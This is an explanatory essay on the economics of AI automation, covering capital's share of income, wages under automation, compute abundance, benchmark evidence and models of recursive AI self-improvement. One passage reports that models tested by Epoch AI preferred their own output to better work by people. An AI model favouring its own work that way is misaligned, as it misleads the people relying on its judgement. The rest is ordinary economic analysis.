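A σ above 1 does not by itself produce capital-driven growth. One example is the hypothetical economy of the first section, with an output of 100, a fixed workforce, σ at 2 and a at 0.4. As in the earlier case with σ at 1.5, its capital is worth three years of output, people save 25 percent of output, and 5 percent of capital wears out each year.

In the first year people save 25 and 15 of capital wears out, so capital grows by 10. But workers become scarcer relative to machines, so each new machine adds less to output than the one before. By the time capital has grown to 2.6 times its original level, output has risen by only 54 percent. Saving and wear are then both about 38, so capital stops growing. Its share of income has risen from 40 to 52 percent and stays there.

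At σ = 2, output per machine never falls below a², or 16 percent, of its original level, however many machines there are. That minimum is worth 5.3 cents a year for each dollar of capital. People save a quarter of it, or 1.3 cents, while 5 cents of capital wears out. Machines would have to become 3.75 times as productive for saving to keep up with wear indefinitely. In general, capital-driven growth requires that

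s × A × a^(σ/(σ − 1)) > δ

where A is output per unit of capital at the start, adjusted for any later improvement in machines. The table shows where the economy ends up if machines improve once, at the start, and then stay the same. Quantities and wages are relative to their original levels.

| Productivity of machines | Number of machines | Output | Capital share | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2.6 times | 1.5 times | 52% | 1.2 times |
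| Doubled | 8.2 times | 4.9 times | 73% | 2.2 times |
| Tripled | 54 times | 32 times | 89% | 5.7 times |
| Ten times as high | grows by about 8% a year | grows by about 8% a year | tends to 100% | grows by about 4% a year |

Growth eventually stops below the threshold and continues forever above it, but crossing the threshold changes the division of income much less. When machines are three times as productive, the economy is still below the threshold for capital-driven growth, but capital already receives 89 percent of income.

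### Whether returns can stay high enough

Trammell and Patel argue that once AI can replace labour, capital's share will rise to 100 percent. The economist Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that they skip the cases in which capital's share rises to 60 or 80 percent and stops. For it to reach 100 percent, the return on an additional machine must always exceed depreciation plus the return savers require for postponing consumption, which Albrecht puts at 3 to 5 percent a year. If the return on an additional machine drops below that total, people stop adding to the capital stock.

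Albrecht adds that the progress that makes AI a good substitute for people also makes last year's AI obsolete. AI hardware might lose 5 percent of its value each year to physical wear and another 20 to 30 percent to obsolescence. Trammell and Patel themselves cite an estimate that graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, lose 30 percent of their value a year. If depreciation is 30 percent a year and savers require a 3 percent return, capital would have to earn 33 percent a year before depreciation, however much of it there was.

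When σ is constant and above 1, the return on capital never falls below a fixed minimum. If that minimum exceeds 33 percent, the requirement that returns stay high for ever is met. In the example with machines ten times as productive, the minimum is 53 percent. The main difficulty is that σ may not stay above 1, for instance because land or energy becomes scarce.

The outcome also depends on how people save. If they save a fixed 25 percent of output and depreciation is 30 percent, machines must be 22.5 times as productive as they were originally, up from 3.75 times, for capital to drive lasting growth. Machines ten times as productive would leave capital's share at 67 percent and would not sustain growth. If people instead keep saving whenever capital earns more than 33 percent, as in Albrecht's model, machines need to be only about six times as productive. But at ten times the original productivity,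 these savers would eventually have to spend 56 percent of output replacing the capital that depreciates each year.

Albrecht's point about obsolescence is weaker because an outdated chip, unlike a worn-out machine, can still do the same calculations as before, unless its owner scraps it because electricity or space is too scarce. The chip loses value because the same money now buys a better one. If obsolescence takes away 25 percent of its value each year, a dollar must buy a third more computing power each year. In the example with fixed saving, raising depreciation from 5 to 30 percent multiplies the threshold by six, but machines that improve by a third every year would make up the difference in a little over six years. If progress stopped, obsolescence would stop too. Fast progress may therefore delay capital-driven growth, but it is unlikely to prevent it.

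### Machines that make machines

People who argue that growth could become capital-driven often talk about robots that build robots. Albrecht points out that this could mean several things, such as machines that need nobody to run them, machines that supply their own energy and materials, or cheaper production of new equipment. Each would raise the return on capital or lower the cost of adding to it. Albrecht says that whether these effects would be large enough to make growth capital-driven is a quantitative question.

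Trammell and Patel have in mind a whole supply chain, from mines to chip plants, that can expand without additional workers. No single factory would have to copy itself on its own site. The economists Dilip Mookherjee and Debraj Ray worked out what such a chain requires, in a model that Trammell and Korinek summarise. In this model, robots can replace people in making ordinary goods. If making robots still requires people, the number of workers limits the number of robots, output reaches a ceiling, and labour's share of income approaches 100 percent. But if capital is plentiful and one robot's work in a robot factory yields more than one new robot, robots can multiply without people, and labour's share falls to zero.

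Mookherjee and Ray named this condition after the mathematician John von Neumann, who studied machines that reproduce themselves. Von Neumann also developed a way to calculate how fast an economy could grow if it reinvested everything it made. Governments publish input-output tables, which record how much steel, electricity and other goods each industry buys to produce a dollar of output. Economists can combine these tables with figures on each industry's equipment and how quickly it wears out to calculate the fastest rate at which all the industries could expand together.

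Applied to US data for 398 industries, this method implies that a fully automated economy could double in about 14 months if plants ran as hard as they could in a national emergency, or in nine months if they never stopped. The calculation assumes that AI and robots can already do every job, and that technology otherwise stays as it is today. In this scenario, a robot body costs $30,000 and replaces about four full-time workers, because it can work day and night, so it pays for itself in about six weeks. A data-centre server costs $425,000, including its share of the building and power supply, and replaces the mental work of more than a hundred people. Mining needs twice as much equipment as now, to allow for poorer ores and a switch to renewable energy. New equipment takes a month to come into use, and new buildings take six.

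The cost of the server depends on an estimate of the human brain's computing power that could be wrong by a factor of a hundred or more. This uncertainty has a limited effect on how fast the economy could grow, because robots and computers are a small part of what it has to build. Even if both cost ten times as much, the economy would double in a little over two years at today's operating hours, not counting construction delays or poorer ores. Tables for other industrial countries give similar results.

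These figures bear on Albrecht's objection. An economy that doubles in 14 months while reinvesting everything earns a return of roughly 60 percent a year on its capital after depreciation. Subtracting another 25 percentage points for obsolescence would still leave about 35 percent, and savers require only 3 to 5 percent. If machines could do every job, returns would therefore be high enough for capital-driven growth to begin, at least until natural resources became a serious limit.

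But the doubling time is the shortest that today's machinery allows, not a forecast. It applies to an economy that has already reorganised around metals, machinery and construction. The US economy now produces largely services and consumer goods, and would need several years to make the change. People would also consume some of the output. With a plausible rate of saving, the doubling time at emergency operating levels rises from 14 months to a little over two years.

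The method also assumes that doubling an industry's inputs doubles its output. That is reasonable for warehouses but less certain for advanced chips, which depend on a few suppliers and on equipment that takes a long time to make. But the calculation leaves out all improvements in technology other than automation, each of which would raise the growth rate in such an economy.

### The race between automation and accumulation

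The economy would have to pass through partial automation first, and wages could fall during that period even if they had risen for centuries. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models the transition with tasks that differ in the computing power a machine needs to do them. Machines take over the tasks that need the least computing power first. The tasks are gross complements, so labour is valuable as long as people are scarce relative to the tasks that only they can do.

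Labour can stop being scarce before machines can do every task. Suppose there are ten units of capital for each unit of labour, and a unit of either is equally productive at any task it can do. When machines can do 80 percent of tasks, firms can put 12.5 units of capital into each of those tasks but only 5 units of labour into each of the others, so labour is scarcer and earns more. When machines can do 91 percent of tasks, every task gets 11 units of one or the other, and labour no longer earns more than capital. If automation goes further, some people return to tasks that machines can also do, and a unit of labour earns the same as a unit of capital.

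This turning point depends only on the amount of capital per worker. Even if tasks are very hard to substitute for one another, wages can fall sharply while some tasks still require people. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, with ten units of capital per worker and an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of only 0.2, total wages climb steeply until machines can do about 83 percent of tasks, then fall by about 85 percent before automation reaches 91 percent.

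More capital would make labour scarce again. Korinek and Suh therefore describe the transition as a race between automation, which eventually lowers wages, and capital accumulation, which raises them. They simulate four versions of the transition, starting from an economy in which machines do 61 percent of tasks and workers receive two thirds of income.

If machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, output grows by about 2 percent a year and wages grow almost as fast. If machines can do every task within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete, and output eventually grows by 18 percent a year. If full automation takes only five years, wages collapse after about three.

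In the fourth simulation, a burst of automation leaves many hard tasks for people. Wages collapse at first, but after about nine years the economy has built enough capital to make labour scarce again, and wages start to recover. Wages can therefore fall sharply even if full automation never happens, as *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) also points out.

The growth rate of 18 percent depends heavily on saving. Capital earns so much in a fully automated economy that households in the model choose to save 56 percent of output. If they saved 25 percent, Korinek and Suh's formulas would give growth of only 2.5 percent a year. Wages can keep rising in the long run as long as the share of remaining tasks that machines take over each year stays below a limit, and slower capital accumulation would lower that limit from 18 percent to 2.5 percent.

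The table shows what the same formulas give for four speeds of automation, with a saving rate of 56 percent. In each case some tasks always remain for people, although their number keeps shrinking.

| Remaining tasks automated each year | Long-run growth of output | Long-run growth of wages | Long-run labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% a year | 2% a year | 57% |
| 5% | 10% a year | 10% a year | 29% |
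| 12% | 18% a year | 12% a year | tends to zero |
| 20% | 18% a year | none, after a fall to what a machine earns | tends to zero |

When the automation rate is at most 9 percent a year, faster automation makes wages grow faster but lowers labour's share of income. Between 9 and 18 percent, wages still grow, but output grows faster, so labour's share shrinks towards zero. Korinek and Suh's paper gives labour's share in this range as tending to one. That must be a mistake, because it contradicts the paper's own growth rates.

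### Wages and the cost of compute

Wages can thus double every six years even when labour's share of income is close to zero. In the earlier example with σ = 2 and machines ten times as productive, wages eventually grow by about 4 percent a year and output by 8 percent, so labour's share halves roughly every 17 years.

Wages stop growing if machines become perfect substitutes for people, but that doesn't make labour worthless, contrary to what Albrecht writes. Even in Restrepo's (2025) model, where AI can do every kind of work and the supply of compute grows without limit, employing a person saves the compute that would otherwise do the job.

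Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, has to expand for the economy to keep growing. Supplementary work, which might include hospitality or the arts, does not. Firms eventually use AI for all bottleneck work, because a fixed number of people could not keep up with growing demand. When that has happened, and if all work is of the bottleneck kind, output is

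Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is the stock of compute, H is the amount of compute that could replace the whole human workforce, and A is the output from one unit of compute. Labour and compute now add to each other, whereas before AI each made the other more productive. More compute therefore raises output without raising wages.

Each worker earns the value of the compute that could do the same job. If the compute needed to replace a nurse would produce $40,000 a year in its best alternative use, the nurse earns $40,000. Hospitals would rent the compute instead if the wage were higher, and would hire more nurses and release compute for other uses if it were lower. The value of the compute that could do the work also caps pay for supplementary work that firms leave to people, since firms would automate that work if wages rose higher. Restrepo assumes that enough compute could make up for the lack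 of a human touch, though some customers may not accept the substitute.

Better algorithms do not necessarily lower these wages. If AI needs half as much compute as before for every kind of work, each unit of compute produces twice as much and is worth twice as much, so the compute that replaces a nurse still costs the same. The nurse's wage falls only if AI improves faster at nursing than at other work.

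Labour's share of income cannot exceed H/(Q + H), so it tends to zero as Q grows, though this could take some time. Restrepo cites estimates that all the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations a second and that a human brain performs between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸. At the lowest figure for the brain, the computers match about a million people. The stock of compute would have to double about 13 times to match the brains of eight billion people and bring the upper limit on labour's share down to a half. At the highest figure, it would have to double about 23 times.

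In other models with perfect substitutes, the wage can keep falling instead of settling at a constant level. Trammell and Korinek compare two versions of Hanson's model, in which people and robots both work with equipment on a fixed amount of land. If technology improves equipment and robots equally, the effective supply of labour grows so fast that the wage falls towards zero. If it improves only the equipment, the wage stays constant. Wages depend on whether the equipment workers use becomes plentiful faster than the robots that replace them.

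Korinek and Suh seem to disagree with Restrepo about whether full automation would make workers poorer than they are now. In Korinek and Suh's model, the wage ends up about 64 percent below its starting level. Restrepo proves that total wages would be at least as high after AGI as before it. To prove this, Restrepo imagines some workers moving to a zone without AI and producing as they used to. They would earn their old wages there, so competition ensures that workers elsewhere earn at least as much in total.

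But people in Restrepo's model need no equipment to do their old jobs. Real workers moving to such a zone would have to rent machines and buildings, which AI would have made more expensive by giving them more profitable uses. Restrepo acknowledges that the proof fails if production needs other scarce inputs, though he expects AI to help expand their supply.

The two results are consistent because they use different starting points for comparison. In Korinek and Suh's model, workers under full automation earn the same wage as they would in an economy with no machines. That wage is lower than at the start of the simulation, when each worker had several units of capital to work with and machines could not yet do their jobs. Today's workers also have a great deal of capital to work with, so Restrepo's proof does not guarantee them their present wages.

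How suddenly wages change depends on whether compute or algorithms are the limiting factor. If firms already know how to automate a job but are short of compute, they automate it gradually, and total wages rise throughout the transition. The wage for a particular skill can fall for a while, but never all at once. If compute is plentiful and firms are waiting for better algorithms, each breakthrough takes effect immediately. People whose work AI cannot yet do may earn unusually high wages, because the scarcity of their skills is the last limit on output. Once AI can do the last of their tasks, their pay drops abruptly to the cost of the compute that can replace them.

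## Copying, scaling and self-improvement

Full automation needs machines that can do every kind of work, which no earlier technology came close to providing. People who expect AI to achieve this usually point to three properties that tractors and presses lack: the owner of a trained model can copy it, more computing power lets a model do more or better work, and AI can help design its successors. These properties could make AI a closer substitute for people, make it more abundant, or speed up technical progress, and the effects on income shares differ greatly between these cases.

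### Copying a skill

A hospital that needs another radiologist has to find someone with years of training, and the tenth radiologist takes as long to train as the first. A developer may spend billions of dollars producing an AI model, but the model is a file of numbers, so a second copy costs almost nothing. Farach and colleagues point out that the owner can still charge for access.

Copying a trained model's file costs little, but each running copy needs chips and electricity, so the limit on skilled work shifts from the number of trained people to the amount of compute. Suppose a model costs $10 billion to train, stays in use for a year, and needs $2,000 of compute per copy. With a million copies, each costs $12,000, including its share of the training cost. With 100 million copies, each costs $2,100, nearly all of it for compute. The developer has to charge more than the running cost to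 recover the $10 billion, and that margin is income for owners.

Copying an AI model increases the amount of work it can do but not the range of tasks. RAND, an American research institute, models two extreme cases. In one, AI remains a tool that makes people more productive. In the other, AI takes the form of agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own at least as well as people and can replicate themselves. If every accountant gets a copy of a better tool, the number of accountants still limits how much accounting gets done, but copies of an agent can do the work of additional accountants.

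Copying could indirectly widen what AI can do. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, by the research group Epoch AI, suggests that millions of copies could pick up missing skills much faster than people do if they learned on the job and shared the results. An apprentice electrician learns from a few hundred houses, but a model could in principle learn from every house its copies had worked on.

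### What more compute buys

A firm with twice as much compute can run twice as many copies of a model, or a larger model that gives better answers. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) note in *The Price of Progress* that much of the progress on difficult tests came from models that cost more to run, so they track the price of a fixed level of performance. Stewart (2026) writes in *The Epoch Brief* that this price is falling faster for AI than it did for any other transformative technology.

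The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth has since slowed further, but they are not statistically significant.

According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026), the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the total computing power of the chips grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power therefore supported almost 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier, largely because newer chips suit this work better. By comparison, the world's human workforce grows by about 1 percent a year.

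Estimates of how many workers a stock of chips is equivalent to are much less certain. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had the hardware for about 7 million "digital workers", with a plausible range from 400,000 to 300 million. OpenAI's models produced about 19 trillion tokens (the pieces of words that a model reads and writes) a day. A person thinks at a rate of roughly 240,000 tokens per working day, so this output would equal that of 80 million people. But on software tasks GPT-5 used between 800,000 and 8 million tokens to do a programmer's day of work, which implies between 2.4 and 24 million workers. Dividing OpenAI's compute by a common estimate of the brain's computing power gives only about 100,000 workers.

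A year later Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated how much work AI agents could do at the end of 2027. They used projected shipments of the memory that AI chips need to calculate how many chips could be made, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run. Working day and night, agents based on the most capable models would supply as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. With a cheaper Chinese model, the same hardware would supply as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees.

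All these estimates count hours of work on tasks that AI can already do, so they measure how abundant AI is becoming but not how many jobs it could take over.

### Why abundance is not enough

Abundance raises an input's share of income only if the input is a gross substitute for the others. If agent capacity grows 4.6-fold in a year while everything else stays the same, the ratio of AI's income to labour's roughly doubles when σ is 2, but falls by 78 percent when σ is 0.5. After three such years, the ratio has risen tenfold in the first case and fallen by 99 percent in the second. An argument that cheap copies and more chips will raise the capital share therefore also needs to show that AI is a gross substitute for labour.

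Whether AI agents keep their value as they multiply depends on the range of tasks they can do. While people still do some of those tasks because compute is scarce, each extra agent replaces human labour and is worth close to what it would cost to employ a person, so agents keep their value as their numbers grow. Once AI is doing every task it can, additional agents are added to tasks that are already cheap, and their value falls. New abilities allow them to be used for other tasks instead.

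Growth in chips at the present rate makes the complementarity problem worse unless AI's abilities spread very quickly to new tasks. Consider an economy where AI is the only machine, the workforce is fixed, AI already does every task it can, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5. If agent capacity grows 4.6-fold in a year and AI starts with 10 percent of tasks, it has to reach 19 percent by the end of the year to keep its share of income from falling. If it starts with half of all tasks, it has to reach 68 percent.

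Much demand was still unmet in 2026. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found in May that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply. Li and Bye are less sure that this will last. If the leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. But if only 20 percent of the projected compute served paying customers at current prices, revenue would be between $2.6 and $5.3 trillion. So demand has to grow even faster than it has so far, or prices will fall, or some chips will have no customers.

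Revenue in the first years after an invention is weak evidence about σ once the invention is widespread. Fivefold revenue growth at falling prices looks like gross substitution, since customers are increasing their use by more than the price falls, but any successful new product takes a growing share of spending at first. Computers' share of US private business income rose until around 2000, then began to fall.

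### How broad AI's abilities are

The Remote Labor Index is one of the more direct tests of breadth because it uses whole freelance projects that someone once paid for, in architecture, graphic design, video, audio, data analysis and other fields. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with a paid professional's, and the score is the share of projects in which the AI's is at least as good. The first four figures in the table come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The last two come from *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, which the AI company Anthropic published in November 2026.

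| Model | Projects done at least as well as by a professional |
|---|---|
| Best agent when the index appeared in October 2025 | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | about 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

A rise from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in about a year is extremely fast, though part of the early gain came from better software around the models. The underlying skill may also have improved less than it appears. If a project has ten equally hard steps and one failure spoils the result, the success rate per step would have risen from 69 to 92 percent. The same arithmetic suggests that the remaining failures could disappear quickly. Until they do, someone has to find and repair the faulty step, so AI still partly complements that person's labour.

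Epoch AI tested six models on its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent against that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stop at their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

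The two results are compatible. A freelance project comes with a description of what the client wants, while much of a researcher's job is deciding what is worth finding out. Judgement may therefore be the kind of weak link that keeps labour valuable. But averages of 65 and 82 percent are close enough to the standard that another year of progress at the recent pace could close the gap.

Both tests cover only work done on computers. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judges that the model is "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, though it has important gaps that have become harder to describe. Mollick's definition excludes the physical world, dealings with other people, and most actual jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many. By late 2026, then, there was good evidence that AI was becoming a substitute for people across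 a widening range of computer work, but this was far from showing that it was a gross substitute for labour as a whole.

### Research that improves itself

Self-improvement could make AI either more abundant or broader, because researchers can aim for models that are cheaper to run or for models that can do new things. The largest claims about growth concern AI that does research, rather than AI that learns from use. Economists describe research with an idea production function:

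dA/dt = R^λ × A^φ

A is the level of technology, R is the amount of research effort, and dA/dt is how much technology improves per unit of time. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help, and is below 1 if they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ (phi, a different quantity from Jones and Tonetti's Φ) measures how existing technology affects new discoveries. Past discoveries make new ones easier if φ is above zero, and harder if it is below zero because the easy ideas are running out.

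Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, R^λ × A^(φ − 1). If φ is below 1, a fixed number of researchers produces ever slower growth, and constant growth requires research effort to keep rising. In that case

growth of technology = λ/(1 − φ) × growth of research effort

Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that φ is about −2 for the economy as a whole. If λ is 1, research effort then has to grow by 3 percent a year for technology to improve by 1 percent a year. Countries have increased research effort by training more researchers, but they cannot do this for ever.

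Automation removes the dependence on population. Suppose that AI does all AI research, the stock of chips is fixed, and A is the quality of the algorithms. An improvement that halves the compute each AI researcher needs then doubles the number of researchers, so R rises in proportion to A, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = constant × A^(λ + φ)

Growth accelerates without limit if λ + φ is above 1. If the sum is 2 and the first doubling of A takes a year, the second takes six months and the third takes three, so A would become infinite within two years. If the sum is exactly 1, every doubling takes a year. With the economy-wide values, the sum is −1, and each doubling takes four times as long as the one before.

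The condition λ + φ > 1 is the same as λ/(1 − φ) > 1, so past data can in principle test it. It holds if algorithms have improved faster than the research effort that went into them. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that the empirical evidence is consistent with such a feedback loop overcoming diminishing returns. An estimate for the whole economy could be much too pessimistic for AI software, a young field in which progress has been unusually fast, but it could be a fair guide to the field once it is older.

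Partial automation has a weaker effect. Trammell and Korinek present a model in which capital does part of the work, and the technology that makes capital more productive improves as a by-product of production. σ between tasks is 1, and population growth drives long-run growth. If φ is −2, λ is 1 and the population grows by 1 percent a year, output grows by 1.2 percent a year when capital does a third of the work, 2 percent when it does 60 percent, and 4.5 percent when it does 70 percent. When capital does more than 75 percent of the work, growth accelerates without limit. A σ below 1 would prevent this acceleration as long as some tasks still needed people.

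If machines can also produce all goods, including more machines, φ matters much less. Capital then grows at a rate proportional to A, and if all of it also contributes to research, the equations reduce to dA/dt = constant × A² in the long run. Growth accelerates without limit even if φ is −2, because the machines doing research multiply faster than ideas become harder to find. Such an economy could therefore have a growth explosion even if better software alone could not cause one, at least until natural resources ran short.

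### Whether hardware holds research back

The calculation for fixed hardware assumes that AI researchers need only the compute they run on. In practice they also need compute for experiments. When a thousand AI researchers share the chips that used to serve ten people, each has to wait longer to test an idea. Whether this stops the feedback loop depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ) between compute and research labour (human and AI combined).

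Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* combines research labour and compute in a CES function. If the two are gross complements, there is a limit to how much even an unlimited number of brilliant researchers can speed up progress. With equal weights on the two inputs, the maximum speed-up is a factor of 2^(σ/(1 − σ)), where σ is the elasticity of substitution. This is a special case of Jones and Tonetti's formula for the effect of making some tasks free.

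| σ between compute and research labour | Greatest possible speed-up with fixed compute |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.7 | 5 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.9 | 512 times |
| 1 or above | no limit |

Forethought's illustration uses the value in the third row of the table. A speed-up of 32 times would compress a year of progress into less than 12 days, so progress could become extraordinarily fast even if compute is a bottleneck. That pace would not last on fixed hardware, because ideas would keep getting harder to find while effective research stayed at its maximum. An estimate would also have to be very precise, because values of 0.7 and 0.9 are hard to tell apart in most economic data but give maximum speed-ups that differ by a factor of 100.

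Published estimates are far less precise than that. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In their simplest model, compute and research labour are gross substitutes. In another, which accounts for the growing size of the best AI models, they are gross complements. The results depend on what counts as an experiment. A given amount of computation has become much cheaper, and companies have shifted their spending towards it, as they would with a substitute. But if useful experiments must be nearly as large as the best AI models, experiments have become more expensive, and companies spend more on them because they cannot do without them.

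Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in AI capabilities. He also wrote that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, less than outsiders had typically estimated. This suggests that progress does not require ever larger training runs. But Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Companies find better algorithms by running large numbers of experiments, so a company can use less compute for its final training run and still be short of chips for research.

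### Whether a million researchers can work at once

Even with enough chips, some research cannot happen any faster. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. However many join the team, they won't manage it in the next ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them, test them and then start again with what they have learned. The idea production function has no such limit, since enough researchers can make A grow arbitrarily fast even when λ is well below 1.

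Trammell proposes that effective research equals either the raw research input or the amount of research that current technology can usefully divide up and recombine, whichever is smaller. Software that coordinates teams of agents raises this ceiling. An accurate simulator of the factory would also raise it, because engineers could test many changes at once. In the past, the number of researchers was usually the tighter limit, so there is little evidence about the ceiling.

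Once research is fully automated, growth depends on how quickly the ceiling rises. If the ceiling keeps pace with the number of AI researchers, the usual condition for an explosion still applies. If it rises more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, growth still explodes, but later. If it rises just fast enough to support steady growth, automation may make growth faster without making it accelerate forever. In that case, data showing that algorithms have improved faster than research effort would not be enough to predict an explosion.

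AI research has two obvious limits of this kind. Some calculations in a training run must wait for earlier ones, so extra chips allow more runs but do not shorten each one. Researchers must also avoid duplicating one another's work, and copies of one model tend to have the same ideas. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. But new copies don't need years of schooling and can share code and results immediately, so replacing human researchers with AI could raise the ceiling a great deal at once. Trammell also expects AI researchers to become more diverse and better at judging which ideas to pursue, which would speed up research even if their number did not grow.

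Nobody has measured the point at which adding AI agents to a research problem stops helping. Trammell suggests testing this by giving teams of different sizes the same problem and a fixed period to work on it.

### Signs of acceleration in 2026

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) gives the most detailed figures on how much research AI can already do. In October, OpenAI's agents completed without help an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Success rates ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* shows how fast such use has been growing.

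If a 46 percent completion rate meant that agents instantly did 46 percent of all research work, and people took as long as before on the rest, research would go 1.85 times as fast. The actual speed-up is probably smaller, because researchers choose which tasks to hand over and have to check the results.

Google DeepMind reported in October that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The laboratory's internal index of capabilities rose at a steady rate. The Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the laboratory put down to more compute and organisational investment. Yet in an interview published at the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders,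 called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

Both statements can be true. When φ is below 1, technology improves at a steady rate only if research effort keeps growing. AI could be supplying much of that growth, in which case progress would have slowed without it, even though the index shows no acceleration. But the index would also be steady if AI made little difference and the growth came from Google adding chips and staff, and an interview is not enough evidence to tell which explanation is right.

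METR, which tests AI models, reached a more worrying conclusion in its outside assessment of Anthropic. According to a summary by Globaia, METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the following year, and saw a significant risk of even faster acceleration. The estimate was subjective, and Anthropic withheld from publication most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

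To find out whether AI research has become self-reinforcing, economists would need to compare the rate of progress with all the research inputs, including people, chips and the work of AI agents. The feedback loop would still be weak if progress sped up only as much as chips and staff increased. A larger speed-up would mean that AI was adding research effort beyond what the extra chips and staff could explain.

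## Whether intelligence can replace physical capital

If AI research became self-reinforcing, it would supply more and better thinking, but production also requires machines, materials, energy and land. Whether more thinking can make up for a shortage of these is a separate question from whether AI can replace workers. For example, AI could in principle do every job in a car factory and still be unable to make two cars from the steel needed for one.

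*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) keeps the two questions apart with a single production function:

Y = F(K, G(H, AI))

K is all equipment that acts on the physical world, including robots and the computers that AI runs on. H is human thinking, which G combines with AI thinking. The elasticity of substitution (σ) inside G measures how easily AI replaces people, and the paper predicts that it will rise as AI improves. The σ inside F measures how easily human or AI thinking replaces equipment, and the paper assumes that it is below 1.

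The elasticity between equipment and thinking also affects wages. Yango shows that AI lowers the wage only if σ between AI and labour is above a threshold, which equals the elasticity between equipment and thinking divided by physical capital's share of income. If that share is about a third, the threshold is about 3 in the nested model of the first section, where the elasticity is 1, but only about 1.8 if the elasticity is 0.6. The threshold falls because extra thinking adds less to output when equipment is scarce, so it does less to raise the pay of the people AI competes with.

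### Kording and Marinescu's model

Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist, and Ioana Marinescu, a labour economist, built a model around this distinction. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, divide the economy into an intelligence sector, which covers everything people can do remotely, and a physical sector, which covers everything that needs a body or a machine on the spot. Surgery and classroom teaching count as physical, however much thought they take. Total output is

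Y = (τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where P is physical output, I is the output of the intelligence sector, and τ (tau) is the weight on physical output. They set σ between the two sectors at 0.6, so ρ is about −0.67. Each sector has its own production function:

P = (aK^ρ + (1 − a)L_P^ρ)^(1/ρ)

I = (m^(1 − r) × C^r + (1 − m)^(1 − r) × L_I^r)^(θ/r)

K is physical capital and C is AI capital, meaning computing power adjusted for the quality of the algorithms. L_P and L_I are the numbers of workers in each sector, and workers can move freely between the two. AI does a fraction m of the intelligence tasks. The parameter r is 0.55, which makes AI and people gross substitutes in intelligence work. The parameter θ is 0.94, so doubling both inputs slightly less than doubles the sector's output.

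In *The key detail everyone’s getting wrong about AI and the economy*, Kording and Marinescu use a baseball batter to illustrate what they call intelligence saturation. A better brain would predict the ball's path more accurately, but some balls would still be out of reach or too fast for the batter's muscles.

### The ceiling on output

In a hypothetical economy with an output of 100, physical capital earns 40 and workers earn 60. Workers in physical jobs earn 18 of that 60, in line with Kording and Marinescu's figure that manual occupations receive 30 percent of US earnings. The remaining 42 goes to the intelligence sector.

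If intelligence grows without limit while physical output stays the same, the term for intelligence vanishes from the equation, as it did for free tasks in Jones and Tonetti's formula. At σ = 0.6, output rises to at most 0.58^(−1.5), or 2.3 times its original level. A tenfold increase in intelligence achieves most of this gain, raising output by 82 percent. At that point, an extra unit of intelligence is worth about 6 percent of its initial value, and the whole intelligence sector earns 25 instead of 42.

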